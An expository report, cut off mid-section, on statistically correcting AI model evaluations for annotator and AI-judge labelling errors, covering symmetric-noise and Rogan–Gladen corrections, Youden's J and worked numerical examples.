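# Correcting for human labelling errors in model evaluation: known error rates and symmetric noise

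## What is being estimated, and how do wrong labels distort it?

Correcting for labelling error means adjusting a statistic based on human labels to allow for mistakes in those labels. It matters for AI because most model evaluations are counts based on labels. Annotators label a set of items (photographs, posts, exam answers), and an evaluator averages the labels or compares them with the model's answers. Annotators make mistakes, and some of these remain in published test sets. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. The estimates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% for QuickDraw (sketches).

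Evaluators can choose from several corrections. The classical one, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, uses separate rates for how often an annotator turns a true "yes" into a "no" and a true "no" into a "yes". A simpler version assumes that the two rates are equal. Another correction, for work in which a person checks the model's answers, divides the number of changes the person makes by the probability that they catch an error. All of these corrections use the same simple algebraic description of how wrong labels affect a count.

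### The error rate and the mean label

An evaluator may want the model error rate, p, which is the share of the model's answers that are truly wrong. An evaluator with no particular interest in the model may instead want the mean label, θ, which is the average of the true labels when "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Pollsters want a mean label when they ask what share of voters approve of a message. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) also estimates a mean label, the share of views on the image-sharing site Pinterest that went to content that breaks a given policy.

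A model's error rate can differ from the error in its average answer. Suppose a model answered 1,000 yes/no questions, each asking whether a post breaks a site's rules, and 50 of the answers are wrong, so p is 5%. Suppose also that 300 of the posts do break the rules, so θ is 0.30. If 30 of the wrong answers are a "yes" that should have been "no", and 20 are a "no" that should have been "yes", the model answered "yes" 300 − 20 + 30 = 310 times. The average of its answers, f̄, is then 0.31, which is only one percentage point above the true mean even though 5% of the answers are wrong. If there had been 25 mistakes of each kind, the average would have been exactly right.

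Sebastiani (2018) notes in *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* that accuracy on individual items depends on the sum of the false positives and the false negatives, while accuracy about a class's share depends on the difference between them. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) gives an example in which an imperfect classifier correctly reports a total of 1,000 positive items because its false positives and false negatives cancel. So a close match between f̄ and θ is no evidence of a low error rate. A low error rate does guarantee a close match, however, because the gap between f̄ and θ can never exceed p.

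### Blind labelling and verification labelling

An annotator can produce labels in two ways. In blind labelling, the annotator labels the item without seeing the model's answer, and the evaluator compares the two afterwards. In verification labelling, the annotator sees the model's answer and accepts or changes it.

Three probabilities describe how well the annotator does. Label accuracy, a, is the probability that a label is correct. The catch rate, q, is the probability that the annotator flags or changes a wrong model answer. The false-alarm rate, r, is the probability that the annotator flags or changes a correct one. Medical statisticians call q the sensitivity of a test and 1 − r its specificity.

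In blind labelling of yes/no questions, a disagreement between annotator and model counts as a flag. Suppose the annotator has the same accuracy, a, on every kind of item. If the model is wrong, the annotator disagrees with it exactly when the annotator is right, so q = a. If the model is right, the annotator disagrees exactly when the annotator is wrong, so r = 1 − a. With more than two possible answers, q can be higher than a, because the annotator and model can both be wrong and still disagree.

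Verification labelling has no such tie. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model the annotator as someone who corrects a wrong answer with probability q and otherwise leaves the model's answer in place, so r is zero by construction. Real annotators also reject some right answers. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 people figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company emissions reports, and asked whether each figure was correct. The researchers had planted the errors, so they could count both undercorrection (accepting a wrong figure, with rate 1 − q) and overcorrection (rejecting a right figure, with rate r). Participants caught about 82% of spelling-type errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. One figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who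 did not know a fine point of emissions accounting, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

Showing annotators the model's suggestions changes what the evaluator measures. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had groups of five annotators assign themes to 200 excerpts from community conversations, and took the majority vote as the truth. The language model GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 against the votes of annotators who worked blind, and 0.79 against the votes of those who had seen its suggestions (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and superfluous labels). The task was subjective and annotators agreed only moderately, so 0.47 may not be the true figure. But GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, and the whole difference comes from what the annotators saw.

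Blind labelling is cleaner in this respect, but slower. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), annotators took significantly longer to answer a version of the task that proposed no class.

### The bias of the uncorrected estimate

If an annotator checks all 1,000 answers with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, the expected counts are as follows.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
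|---|---|---|---|
| Model answer truly wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Model answer truly right | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| All answers | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The evaluator sees only the bottom row. Taken at face value, it puts the model's error rate at 7.8%, when the truth is 5%.

The general formula follows from the table. A share p of the answers is wrong, and the annotator flags a fraction q of those. The remaining share, 1 − p, is right, and the annotator flags a fraction r of those. Adding the two groups gives

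flagged share = qp + r(1 − p).

Subtracting p gives the bias of the uncorrected estimate:

bias = r(1 − p) − (1 − q)p.

The first term is the false alarms, which push the estimate up, and the second is the misses, which pull it down. Here they are 3.8 points and 1.0 point, so the estimate is 2.8 points too high. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) derive the same bias for the share of answers that people mark as correct. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same relation to AI judges and calls it the classical misclassification relationship. The corrections all solve some version of this relationship for the unknown.

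The sign of the bias depends on how the labels were made. A blind annotator with a = 0.9 would disagree with the model on 45 of the 50 wrong answers and on 95 of the 950 right ones, for an apparent error rate of 14%, nearly triple the true rate of 5%. A checker of the kind Yin and colleagues describe, with q = 0.8 and no false alarms, would change 40 answers, for an apparent error rate of 4%, which is a fifth below the true rate.

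Wrong labels bias the mean label in a similar way. The blind annotator says "yes" to 270 of the 300 posts that break the rules and, wrongly, to 70 of the 700 that do not, so the observed mean is 0.34 instead of 0.30. The general formula for this bias is (1 − a)(1 − 2θ), which is zero when "yes" and "no" are equally common, because the annotator's two kinds of mistake then cancel. The checker without false alarms biases the mean towards the model's answers instead. If it catches wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers at the same rate, the model's 310 "yes" answers become 310 − 24 + 16 = 302, which is closer to 300 but still shifted towards the model's count.

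A single accuracy figure is a poor summary of how well an annotator verifies answers. The annotator in the table labels 40 + 912 = 952 of the 1,000 answers correctly. Someone who accepts every answer without reading it labels 950 correctly, but has a catch rate of zero. Choi and colleagues similarly warn that an AI judge that accepts most answers may look accurate when the model is usually right, even though it hardly tells right answers from wrong ones.

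### Why more labels do not help, and why rare failures are the worst case

The bias of an estimate is the difference between its average over many repetitions of the study and the true value. Its variance measures how widely it scatters around that average. Its standard error is the square root of the variance and gives the typical size of the scatter in the same units as the estimate.

For a flagged share of 7.8%, the standard error is the square root of 0.078 × 0.922 / n, where n is the number of answers in the sample. With 100 answers it is about 2.7 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors) would typically run from 2.5% to 13%, which is wide but includes the true 5%. With 1,000 answers the interval runs from about 6.1% to 9.5% and excludes the true value. With 100,000 it runs from 7.6% to 8.0%. The bias does not depend on n, so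 labelling more answers narrows the interval around 7.8% without moving it closer to 5%.

The harm from this bias depends on how often the model fails. The next table keeps the same annotator (q = 0.8, r = 0.04) and varies the model.

| True error rate | Flagged share | False alarms among the flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 83% |
| 5% | 7.8% | 49% |
| 16.7% | 16.7% | 20% |
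| 30% | 26.8% | 10% |

False alarms and misses cancel out when the true error rate is r/(r + 1 − q), which is one in six for this annotator, and the uncorrected estimate is then correct. The evaluator understates the error rate when it is higher than this and overstates it when it is lower, by a large factor when errors are rare. This is because false alarms come from the large group of right answers, so their number barely falls as the model improves. When a model's true error rate drops from 5% to 1%, the share of answers flagged as wrong drops only from 7.8% to 4.8%.

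Even a very good labeller can greatly overestimate how common a rare violation is. Dobi and colleagues consider a violation that makes up 0.1% of views and a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content. About half of what it flags is then harmless. If it catches 90% of violations, the measured rate is still 90% too high. Their labeller is a language model, but the same arithmetic applies to human labellers.

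Even when a strong model appears to fail a public benchmark question, the fault can lie in the question or its grading. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports what physicists found when they reviewed questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. Across three benchmarks built from public exercises and exams, 148 of the 152 cases were faults in the question, the reference solution or the grading, and only four were mistakes by the model. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference solution was the equivalent √6P/18. The figures do not yield a value of r, because the apparent failures were flagged using answer keys and grading software, and the physicists reviewed only questions with no accepted answer.

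Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found a milder version in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. According to one careful relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels in its validation set are wrong. Among the images on which all 66 classifiers in one group were marked wrong, 61% of the original labels are wrong.

### What the corrections take for granted

To correct the bias, an evaluator has to know the annotator's error rates, which cannot be worked out from the flagged share alone. In the running case, the annotator flags 7.8% of answers when the model's true error rate is 5%. A flawless annotator would flag the same share if the true error rate were 7.8%, and so would an annotator who catches 80% of errors and raises no false alarms if it were 9.75%. Even a perfect model would have 7.8% of its answers flagged if the annotator raised false alarms at that rate. Choi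 and colleagues state that when the annotators' reliability is unknown, one noisy label per answer generally does not determine the model's accuracy, and the evaluator needs further assumptions, or repeated or expert labels.

The corrections also assume that each item has a true label. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write an observed label as a true label plus an error, following survey research and psychological testing. They then ask what happens if the true label differs between annotators. That may be a better description of a task such as spotting hate speech, because two careful people who disagree about a post may both be accurately reporting how they understand the rule. In that case there is no single p to recover, only an error rate relative to each person's reading, and q and r lose their meaning too, because both refer to answers that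 are "truly" wrong or right.

Disagreement over the correct label also arises in tasks that aren't matters of taste. ImageNet's labels only identify what is in a photograph, and people have relabelled its validation images twice. Guo reports that one relabelling found 11.1% of the original labels wrong, the other found 15.7%, and the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images. They therefore disagreed on 14% of the images, more than the first relabelling counted as errors. The running case has the same problem. If careful moderators disagreed on only 40 of the 1,000 posts, the model's error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 9%, depending on which posts those were and whose judgement was used, and no algebra applied to the flags could narrow that range.

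One response is to remove such items. Northcutt and colleagues showed each suspect label to five workers. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that the workers rejected, only 1,428 had a replacement that a majority agreed on. For the rest, a majority saw both candidate objects in the picture, a majority saw neither, or there was no majority. The researchers left those images out when they computed corrected accuracy because they found it unclear how to score a model on them. This keeps p well defined, but only for the remaining items, which are likely to be easier.

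## How does the symmetric-noise correction work?

The symmetric-noise correction uses only one fact about the annotator, the label accuracy a. In its basic form, it applies to blind labelling of yes/no questions. It assumes that a label is wrong with probability 1 − a, regardless of the true label and of whether the model got the item right.

### Deriving the correction

For blind yes/no labels, the catch rate q equals a and the false-alarm rate r equals 1 − a. Putting these into the formula for the flagged share, qp + r(1 − p), gives the disagreement rate, d:

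d = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a).

Collecting the terms in p turns this into d = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)p. Even a perfect model meets disagreement at a rate of 1 − a, and each extra point of true error adds 2a − 1 points. To recover the error rate, the evaluator subtracts the starting level and divides by the slope:

p = (d − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1).

Suppose an annotator who is 80% accurate labels the 1,000 posts from the running case, where the model gets 50 wrong. On average, the annotator will disagree with the model on 40 of the 50 wrong answers and 190 of the 950 right ones. That makes 230 disagreements, or 23%, most of them the annotator's own mistakes. The correction gives (0.23 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.05, which is the model's true error rate.

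The mean label has the same correction. If Y is the average of the annotator's labels, then Y = θa + (1 − θ)(1 − a), and so

θ = (Y + a − 1) / (2a − 1).

The annotator says "yes" to 240 of the 300 posts that break the rules and to 140 of the 700 that do not. Y is therefore 0.38, and the corrected mean is 0.18 / 0.60 = 0.30. This version does not use the model's answers, so it does not matter whether the annotator and the model tend to make mistakes on the same posts.

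### Warner's spinner

The formula for the mean label comes from survey research. Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, wanted honest answers to questions that people are reluctant to answer. In one version of his method, the interviewee spins a spinner out of the interviewer's sight. The pointer lands on "true" with a known probability and otherwise on "false", and the interviewee accordingly makes a true or false statement about which of two groups they belong to. A single answer reveals little because the interviewer does not know where the pointer landed. But the interviewer knows how often the spinner produces false statements, and can remove their effect from the total using the formula above, with a as the probability of "true".

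Adding errors on purpose can make a survey more accurate. Warner considers a population in which 60% of people belong to group A and 10% of the rest would falsely claim to if asked directly. A direct survey would overestimate the group's share by four percentage points on average. With 1,000 interviews, a spinner with a = 0.9 cuts the mean squared error (the variance plus the square of the bias) to about a fifth of the direct survey's, provided that everyone cooperates. With a = 0.6, the spinner adds so much noise that the mean squared error is more than three times the direct survey's.

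Symmetric noise is a safe assumption for Warner because whoever makes the spinner sets a, and the spinner behaves the same way for every interviewee. An evaluator cannot set an annotator's accuracy and has to get the figure elsewhere, and small mistakes in that figure can distort the corrected error rate. If the annotator in the running case were really 82% accurate and the evaluator assumed 80%, the expected disagreement rate would be 21.2% and the corrected error rate would be 2% instead of the true 5%.

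### More than two classes

For questions with K possible answers, the usual extension assumes that the annotator's errors are spread evenly. The annotator picks the right class with probability a and each of the wrong classes with probability b = (1 − a)/(K − 1). *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016) defines a randomizing device of this kind for collecting sensitive data from users, as a successor to Warner's spinner. The corrected share of any one class is

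(observed share − b) / (a − b).

For the model's error rate, the evaluator also has to allow for cases in which the annotator and the model are both wrong. They then agree only if they have picked the same wrong class, which happens with probability b. The disagreement rate is p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 − a), and solving for p gives

p = (d − (1 − a)) / (a − b).

With two classes, b equals 1 − a, and this becomes the earlier formula. With five classes and a label accuracy of 80%, b is 0.05. A model with a 5% error rate disagrees with 23.75% of the labels, and the correction gives (0.2375 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.05) = 5%.

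If an annotator stays 80% accurate when a question has more classes, the estimated error rate becomes slightly more precise, because a − b is larger. *Frequency Estimation of Correlated Multi-attribute Data under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) reports that the variance grows linearly with the number of classes. This happens because privacy rules fix the ratio of a to b, so accuracy falls as classes are added. At a ratio of four to one, it falls from 80% with two classes to 50% with five and 31% with ten.

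The assumption that errors are evenly spread is doubtful for human labels, since people tend to confuse similar classes, and other labellers may do the same. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), an independent labeller disagreed with the reference answers to 33 multiple-choice questions. In 18 of these (55%), the labeller chose the one option that the researchers had marked as easy to confuse with the reference answer. If errors were evenly spread, the expected share would be about 27%. The sample is small, but the 95% interval of 38% to 70% excludes 27%.

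This kind of confusion can distort class shares more than it distorts error rates. Suppose there are five classes, the annotator is 80% accurate, and 55% of the mistakes on any class go to its closest neighbour. If a class that truly makes up 5% of items is the closest neighbour only of a class that makes up 50%, its corrected share is 7.8%. For a model with a true error rate of 5%, the corrected rate is 4.6%, even if every wrong answer from the model is the closest neighbour of the right one.

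### The cost in precision

The correction removes the bias but increases the variance. With n answers in the sample, the observed disagreement rate has a variance of d(1 − d)/n. Subtracting a constant leaves the variance as it was, and dividing by 2a − 1 divides it by the square of that number:

variance = d(1 − d) / (n(2a − 1)²).

In the running case, the disagreement rate of 23% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Dividing by 0.6 gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the corrected error rate, whereas perfect labels on the same 1,000 answers would give 0.7. The 95% interval would typically run from 0.7% to 9.3%, compared with 3.6% to 6.4% for perfect labels. Because the variance is inversely proportional to n, matching the precision of perfect labels takes about (2.2/0.7)² ≈ 10 times as many answers, each with one noisy label.

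Warner splits the variance into two parts, which shows where this cost comes from. Substituting the formula for d gives

variance = p(1 − p)/n + a(1 − a) / (n(2a − 1)²).

The first term is ordinary sampling variation, which would remain even with perfect labels. The second comes from the annotator's mistakes and makes up 90% of the variance in the running case. If the 1,000 answers are the whole benchmark and the evaluator does not want to generalise beyond them, only the second term applies. The standard error is then 2.1 points, whereas with perfect labels it would be zero. *Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimation via Joint Randomized Response* (2025) also uses only the second term, because it estimates a count within a fixed group of people.

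The second term does not depend on p. As a model improves, sampling variation shrinks but the noise from labelling stays the same, so it takes more noisy labels to match one perfect label. The next table shows how many.

| Label accuracy | True error rate 1% | True error rate 5% | True error rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 15 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 46 | 10 | 2.8 |
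| 75% | 77 | 17 | 4.0 |
| 60% | 607 | 127 | 25 |

Warner works out one of these cases, with an accuracy of 75% and a population split evenly between the two groups. About 400 randomized interviews are then as precise as 100 truthful direct ones. Evaluating good models is harder, because the model may be wrong less often than the people who label its answers. This was already true of spam filters in 2009, when Cormack and Kołcz reported in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that labels from users and outside adjudicators had higher error rates than the best filters. Some of those filters had been trained on labels from the same source.

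### Negative estimates and annotators close to chance

The corrected error rate is negative whenever the observed disagreement rate is below 1 − a. If the annotator in the running example disagrees with the model on only 190 answers instead of 230, the estimate is (0.19 − 0.20) / 0.60, or −1.7%. Warner calls estimates outside the range from 0 to 1 a remote possibility in large samples, but his examples concern groups that make up about half the population. With an annotator who is 80% accurate and a model that is wrong 5% of the time, a sample of 1,000 gives a negative estimate about 1% of the time, and a sample of 100 about 20% of the time. If the model is wrong only 1% of the time, a sample of 1,000 gives a negative estimate about 30% of the time.

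An evaluator reporting on a single model can reasonably replace a negative estimate with zero, since an error rate cannot be negative. But doing this routinely reintroduces bias. For the model with a 1% error rate, estimates cut off at zero would average about 1.4% over many samples of 1,000. Evaluators who average results over many tasks should therefore keep negative estimates until after averaging.

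A strongly negative estimate is a sign that an assumption is wrong. If the annotator disagreed with the model on only 100 of the 1,000 answers, the correction would give −17%, which is too far below zero to be explained by chance. Either the annotator is more accurate than the evaluator thought, or the annotator and the model are making the same mistakes.

As a approaches one half, 2a − 1 approaches zero and the corrected estimate becomes very imprecise. With 1,000 answers and a true model error rate of 5%, its standard error is 16 percentage points when the annotator's accuracy is 55% and 79 points when it is 51%. At exactly 50%, the annotator disagrees with the model half the time however good the model is, so no number of labels would help. Below 50%, the labels become informative again. Warner points out that an interviewee who tells the truth 20% of the time is as useful as one who does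 so 80% of the time, because the interviewer can reverse the answers.

### From training classifiers to testing them

Machine-learning researchers adopted symmetric noise as an assumption about the data used to train classifiers, which are programs that sort items into classes. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues credit Angluin and Laird with proposing it in 1988 as "random classification noise". Under this assumption, each training label flips independently with the same probability, which must be below one half.

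Symmetric noise does less harm in training than in evaluation because training only requires a comparison between candidate classifiers. The disagreement rate rises linearly with the true error rate, so with enough data, the classifier that disagrees least with the noisy labels also has the fewest true errors. An evaluator who only wants to know which of two models is better can skip the correction for the same reason. With an annotator who is 80% accurate, models with true error rates of 5% and 10% have expected disagreement rates of 23% and 26%. The order is correct, but the gap shrinks from five percentage points to three, which makes it harder to detect.

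Natarajan and colleagues allow the two kinds of label to flip at different rates. Their method adjusts the loss, the penalty that a classifier receives for each prediction during training, so that its average under noisy labels equals what it would have been under true ones. When the two flip rates are equal, the adjusted loss is

(a × loss against the observed label − (1 − a) × loss against the opposite label) / (2a − 1).

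If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, this is the symmetric-noise correction applied to one item at a time. With a = 0.8, each disagreement counts as 4/3 of an error and each agreement as −1/3. The 230 disagreements and 770 agreements in the running case add up to 306.7 − 256.7 = 50 errors, the true number. The negative score for agreements offsets disagreements that may come from the annotator's mistakes, but it can also push the total below zero.

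Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016) showed in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* that, for many common losses, the labels affect a linear classifier's total loss only through the average product of each item's label and features. Correcting this average for noise is therefore enough to correct the loss, much as an evaluator corrects a mean label.

Some methods that work in training do not work for evaluation. Natarajan and colleagues did not need to know the noise rates in their experiments, because they could try several values and keep those that worked best on held-out data. On one artificial dataset, their methods were over 88% accurate even with 40% of the training labels corrupted. An evaluator cannot choose a this way, because each value gives a different error rate for the model, and comparing these error rates does not reveal which is right.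 Training also does not require an unbiased loss. *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) describes a classifier that is more accurate because it deliberately departs from the unbiased loss. This helps someone who wants a classifier, but an evaluator wants the error rate itself.

Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, applied the assumption to testing. For a labeller with a known mislabelling rate, they worked out how many noisy test items are equivalent, on average, to one with a perfect label. They called the number "surprisingly low" for realistic rates. The table above shows the same for careful labellers and moderately good models, with about two noisy labels equivalent to one perfect label when the model's accuracy is 95% and the labeller's error rate is 5%, but not for models that rarely make errors. According to Su (2024),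 in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, Lam and Stork also estimated a classifier's true error rate from its apparent one, given an assumed error rate for the labeller. Su finds much less research on testing with noisy labels than on training with them.

Lam and Stork's result assumes that the annotator and the model make mistakes independently, which may not be true if both find the same items hard. They also derived upper and lower bounds on the true error rate for when this assumption fails. Such bounds can be wide. Suppose an annotator is wrong on 20% of items and disagrees with the model on 23%. If all the annotator's mistakes are on items the model gets right, the model's error rate is 3%. If the model makes all the same mistakes as the annotator, it is wrong on those 20% of items and also on the 23% where the two disagree, so its error rate is 43%.

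## What changes when misses and false alarms have different rates?

Annotators rarely miss errors exactly as often as they raise false alarms. Someone who flags an answer only when sure it is wrong will raise few false alarms but miss many errors, and a suspicious annotator will do the opposite. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows for this by using two rates, the catch rate q and the false-alarm rate r, instead of the single rate used in the symmetric-noise correction.

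### Deriving the correction

Rogan and Gladen were writing about medical screening, where the flags are positive tests and the quantity of interest is the share of people who have a disease. Their paper, *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), calls the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of that share and gives the adjustment. It starts from the formula for the flagged share, qp + r(1 − p). Collecting the terms in p gives

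flagged share = r + (q − r)p,

and solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − r) / (q − r).

For a blind annotator with the same accuracy a on every item, q = a and r = 1 − a, and the formula becomes the symmetric-noise correction, (d − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1). If the annotator never raises a false alarm, r = 0 and the formula reduces to d / q.

Suppose a cautious annotator with q = 0.70 and r = 0.02 checks the 1,000 posts from the running case. On average the annotator flags 35 of the 50 wrong answers and 19 of the 950 right ones, so the flagged share is 5.4%. The correction gives (0.054 − 0.02) / 0.68 = 5%, the true error rate.

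The adjustment can be large even when both error rates are low. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. An earlier validation study had estimated the rapid test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the raw figure, because wrongly flagging 3.1% of uninfected people would account for most of the 12 positives. The specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, so the corrected prevalence is very uncertain.

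### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

If an evaluator knows only the cautious annotator's overall accuracy and applies the symmetric-noise correction, the result depends on where they measured that accuracy.

| Method | Annotator figures used | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | none | 5.4% |
| Rogan–Gladen | q = 0.70, r = 0.02 | 5.0% |
| Symmetric, accuracy from a half-and-half set | a = 0.84 | −15.6% |
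| Symmetric, accuracy from the target mix | a = 0.966 | 2.1% |

On a calibration set where half the model's answers are wrong, an annotator who correctly labels 70% of the wrong answers and 98% of the right ones has an accuracy of 84%. The symmetric formula then assumes that the annotator flags 16% of right answers as wrong, when the real figure is 2%, so it subtracts 14 points too many. The divisor, 2 × 0.84 − 1 = 0.68, is still correct because it equals q − r (0.70 − 0.02). Dividing the extra 14 points by 0.68 makes the estimated error rate 20.6 points too low for every model, so the differences between models are still correct.

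Measuring accuracy on the target mix, where 5% of answers are wrong, gives 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 96.6%. This figure is correct for the very posts being labelled, yet the estimate is still less than half the true rate. The reason is that the symmetric formula subtracts all the annotator's mistakes from the flagged share, and some of those mistakes are misses, which never added to it. With accuracy measured this way, the false alarms cancel exactly, and the estimate works out as

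p(2q − 1) / (2a − 1).

Here that is 0.05 × 0.40 / 0.932, or 2.1%. If the annotator caught fewer than half of the errors, the estimate would be negative no matter how many answers the evaluator collected.

An evaluator cannot calculate the true error rate from the flagged share and the annotator's overall accuracy alone. A flagged share of 5.4% and an accuracy of 96.6% would also fit an annotator who catches every error and has a false-alarm rate of about 3.5%, in which case the true error rate is 2%. They would fit one who never raises a false alarm but catches only 61% of errors, in which case the true rate is 8.8%. These two rates are bounds of the same kind that Lam and Stork derived for dependent mistakes. To narrow them, the evaluator has to measure the annotator's misses and false alarms separately.

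In this example, the uncorrected 5.4% is closer to the true 5% than either symmetric estimate. This is partly luck, because this annotator's misses and false alarms cancel out at a true error rate of 6.25%, which is close to 5%. For a model with a true error rate of 1%, the flagged share would be 2.7%.

### Youden's J

The denominator q − r is called Youden's J, after W. J. Youden, who proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is usually written as sensitivity + specificity − 1, and it measures how differently the annotator treats wrong and right answers. An annotator who flags everything has a J of zero despite a perfect catch rate. J is also zero for an annotator who flags nothing or who flags 30% of answers at random. Edwards and colleagues point out that when J is zero, the flagged share equals r whatever the true rate is, so it carries no information about the true rate.

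Rogan and Gladen argued that a procedure counts as a test only if q is greater than r. Equivalently, a flagged answer must be more likely to be wrong than an answer picked at random. The cautious annotator easily meets this condition, since 35 of the 54 flagged answers (65%) are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers. The correction also works when J is negative, just as the symmetric one works when accuracy is below 50%.

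*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives J from how well a judge, human or AI, preserves the difference between two models. If the models' true violation rates differ by 10 points, the shares the judge flags differ by 10 × J points on average. The paper therefore recommends choosing judges by J or by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges in the same order. (The 84% measured on the half-and-half set is the cautious annotator's balanced accuracy.) In one of the paper's cases, 8.3% of 1,000 responses were violations. Judge A caught 76% of them with a specificity of 85%, and judge B caught 57% with a specificity of 92%. B had the higher overall accuracy, 90% against 85%, but A had the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49.

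A higher J does not always make the corrected estimate more precise, however. When q and r are known, its variance is

flagged share × (1 − flagged share) / (nJ²),

so a judge who raises many false alarms loses precision through the numerator. For the two judges above, the standard errors with 1,000 responses are almost identical, at about 2.0 and 2.1 percentage points. If only 1% of responses were violations, judge A would need about 11% more responses than judge B to be equally precise, despite the higher J. In simulations by Collot and colleagues, choosing by balanced accuracy picked the best of three judges for ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 68% for plain accuracy. But they drew the violation rates evenly from between 1% and 50%, so few of the simulated models failed rarely.

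The cautious annotator shows the same effect. When the true error rate is 5%, it takes about 2.3 of this annotator's labels to match one perfect label. It takes about 7.1 labels from an annotator with the same J but equal miss and false-alarm rates (q = 0.84, r = 0.16), because that annotator produces more false alarms.

### Which way the uncorrected estimate errs

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider an AI judge used to estimate a model's accuracy. The judge accepts 90% of correct responses, which they call its sensitivity, and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, its specificity. Because they count correct responses as the positives, the judge has q = 0.70 and r = 0.10 in this report's notation. If θ now stands for the model's true accuracy, the judge accepts a share 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) of responses.

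| True accuracy | Share the judge accepts | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48% | +18 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |
| 99% | 89.4% | −9.6 |

The bias changes sign at a true accuracy of 75%, the crossing point given earlier (an error rate of r/(r + 1 − q), here 25%). The judge overestimates the model's accuracy below that point and underestimates it above. A perfect model would score 90%.

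Lee and colleagues simulated this judge at 21 levels of true accuracy, with 1,000 test responses each time. At all but a few of those levels, the usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy.

### Flagged shares that the rates cannot explain

As the true error rate goes from 0 to 100%, the expected flagged share goes from r to q. A flagged share outside this range gives an estimate below 0 or above 1. As with the symmetric correction, an estimate far outside the possible range means that an assumption is wrong, here the value of q or r. Edwards and colleagues suggest using this check to rule out guessed values of q and r when nobody has measured them. In the running case, a flagged share of 5.4% in a large sample rules out any false-alarm rate above 5.4% for an annotator who does better than chance. The evaluator could therefore have rejected the half-and-half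 accuracy of 84%, which implied a false-alarm rate of 16%, without knowing the true error rate.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, the model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. False alarms alone would make 3.2% of pairs look similar, so the researchers set the estimate to zero whenever the observed share was lower.

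A zero of this kind can be badly misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that screened the work of transaction-handling agents and reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. With nothing flagged, the numerator of the correction is −r, so the estimate is zero or negative whatever the catch rate. The judge's catch rate, measured elsewhere, was about 20%. If it had caught each defect independently at that rate, it would have missed all 23 less than 1% of the time. The paper notes that the 20% was measured over patterns of defects, while the correction needs a rate for single conversational turns, which is one reason not to trust the figure here. The judge may also have been unable to detect the kinds of defect in that batch, and no formula can recover errors of a kind that never gets flagged.

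### Several classes

With more than two classes, the two rates become a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the annotator gives each label to items of each true class. Suppose moderators sort posts into fine, spam and abuse, and the true shares are 80%, 15% and 5%.

| Label given | If truly fine | If truly spam | If truly abuse | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 90% | 10% | 20% | 74.5% |
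| Spam | 5% | 80% | 10% | 16.5% |
| Abuse | 5% | 10% | 70% | 9.0% |

Each row is an equation. The observed share of "abuse" is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.09, nearly double the true share. An evaluator who knows the matrix but not the true shares has three equations in three unknowns. Solving them amounts to multiplying the observed shares by the inverse of the matrix:

true shares = C⁻¹ × observed shares,

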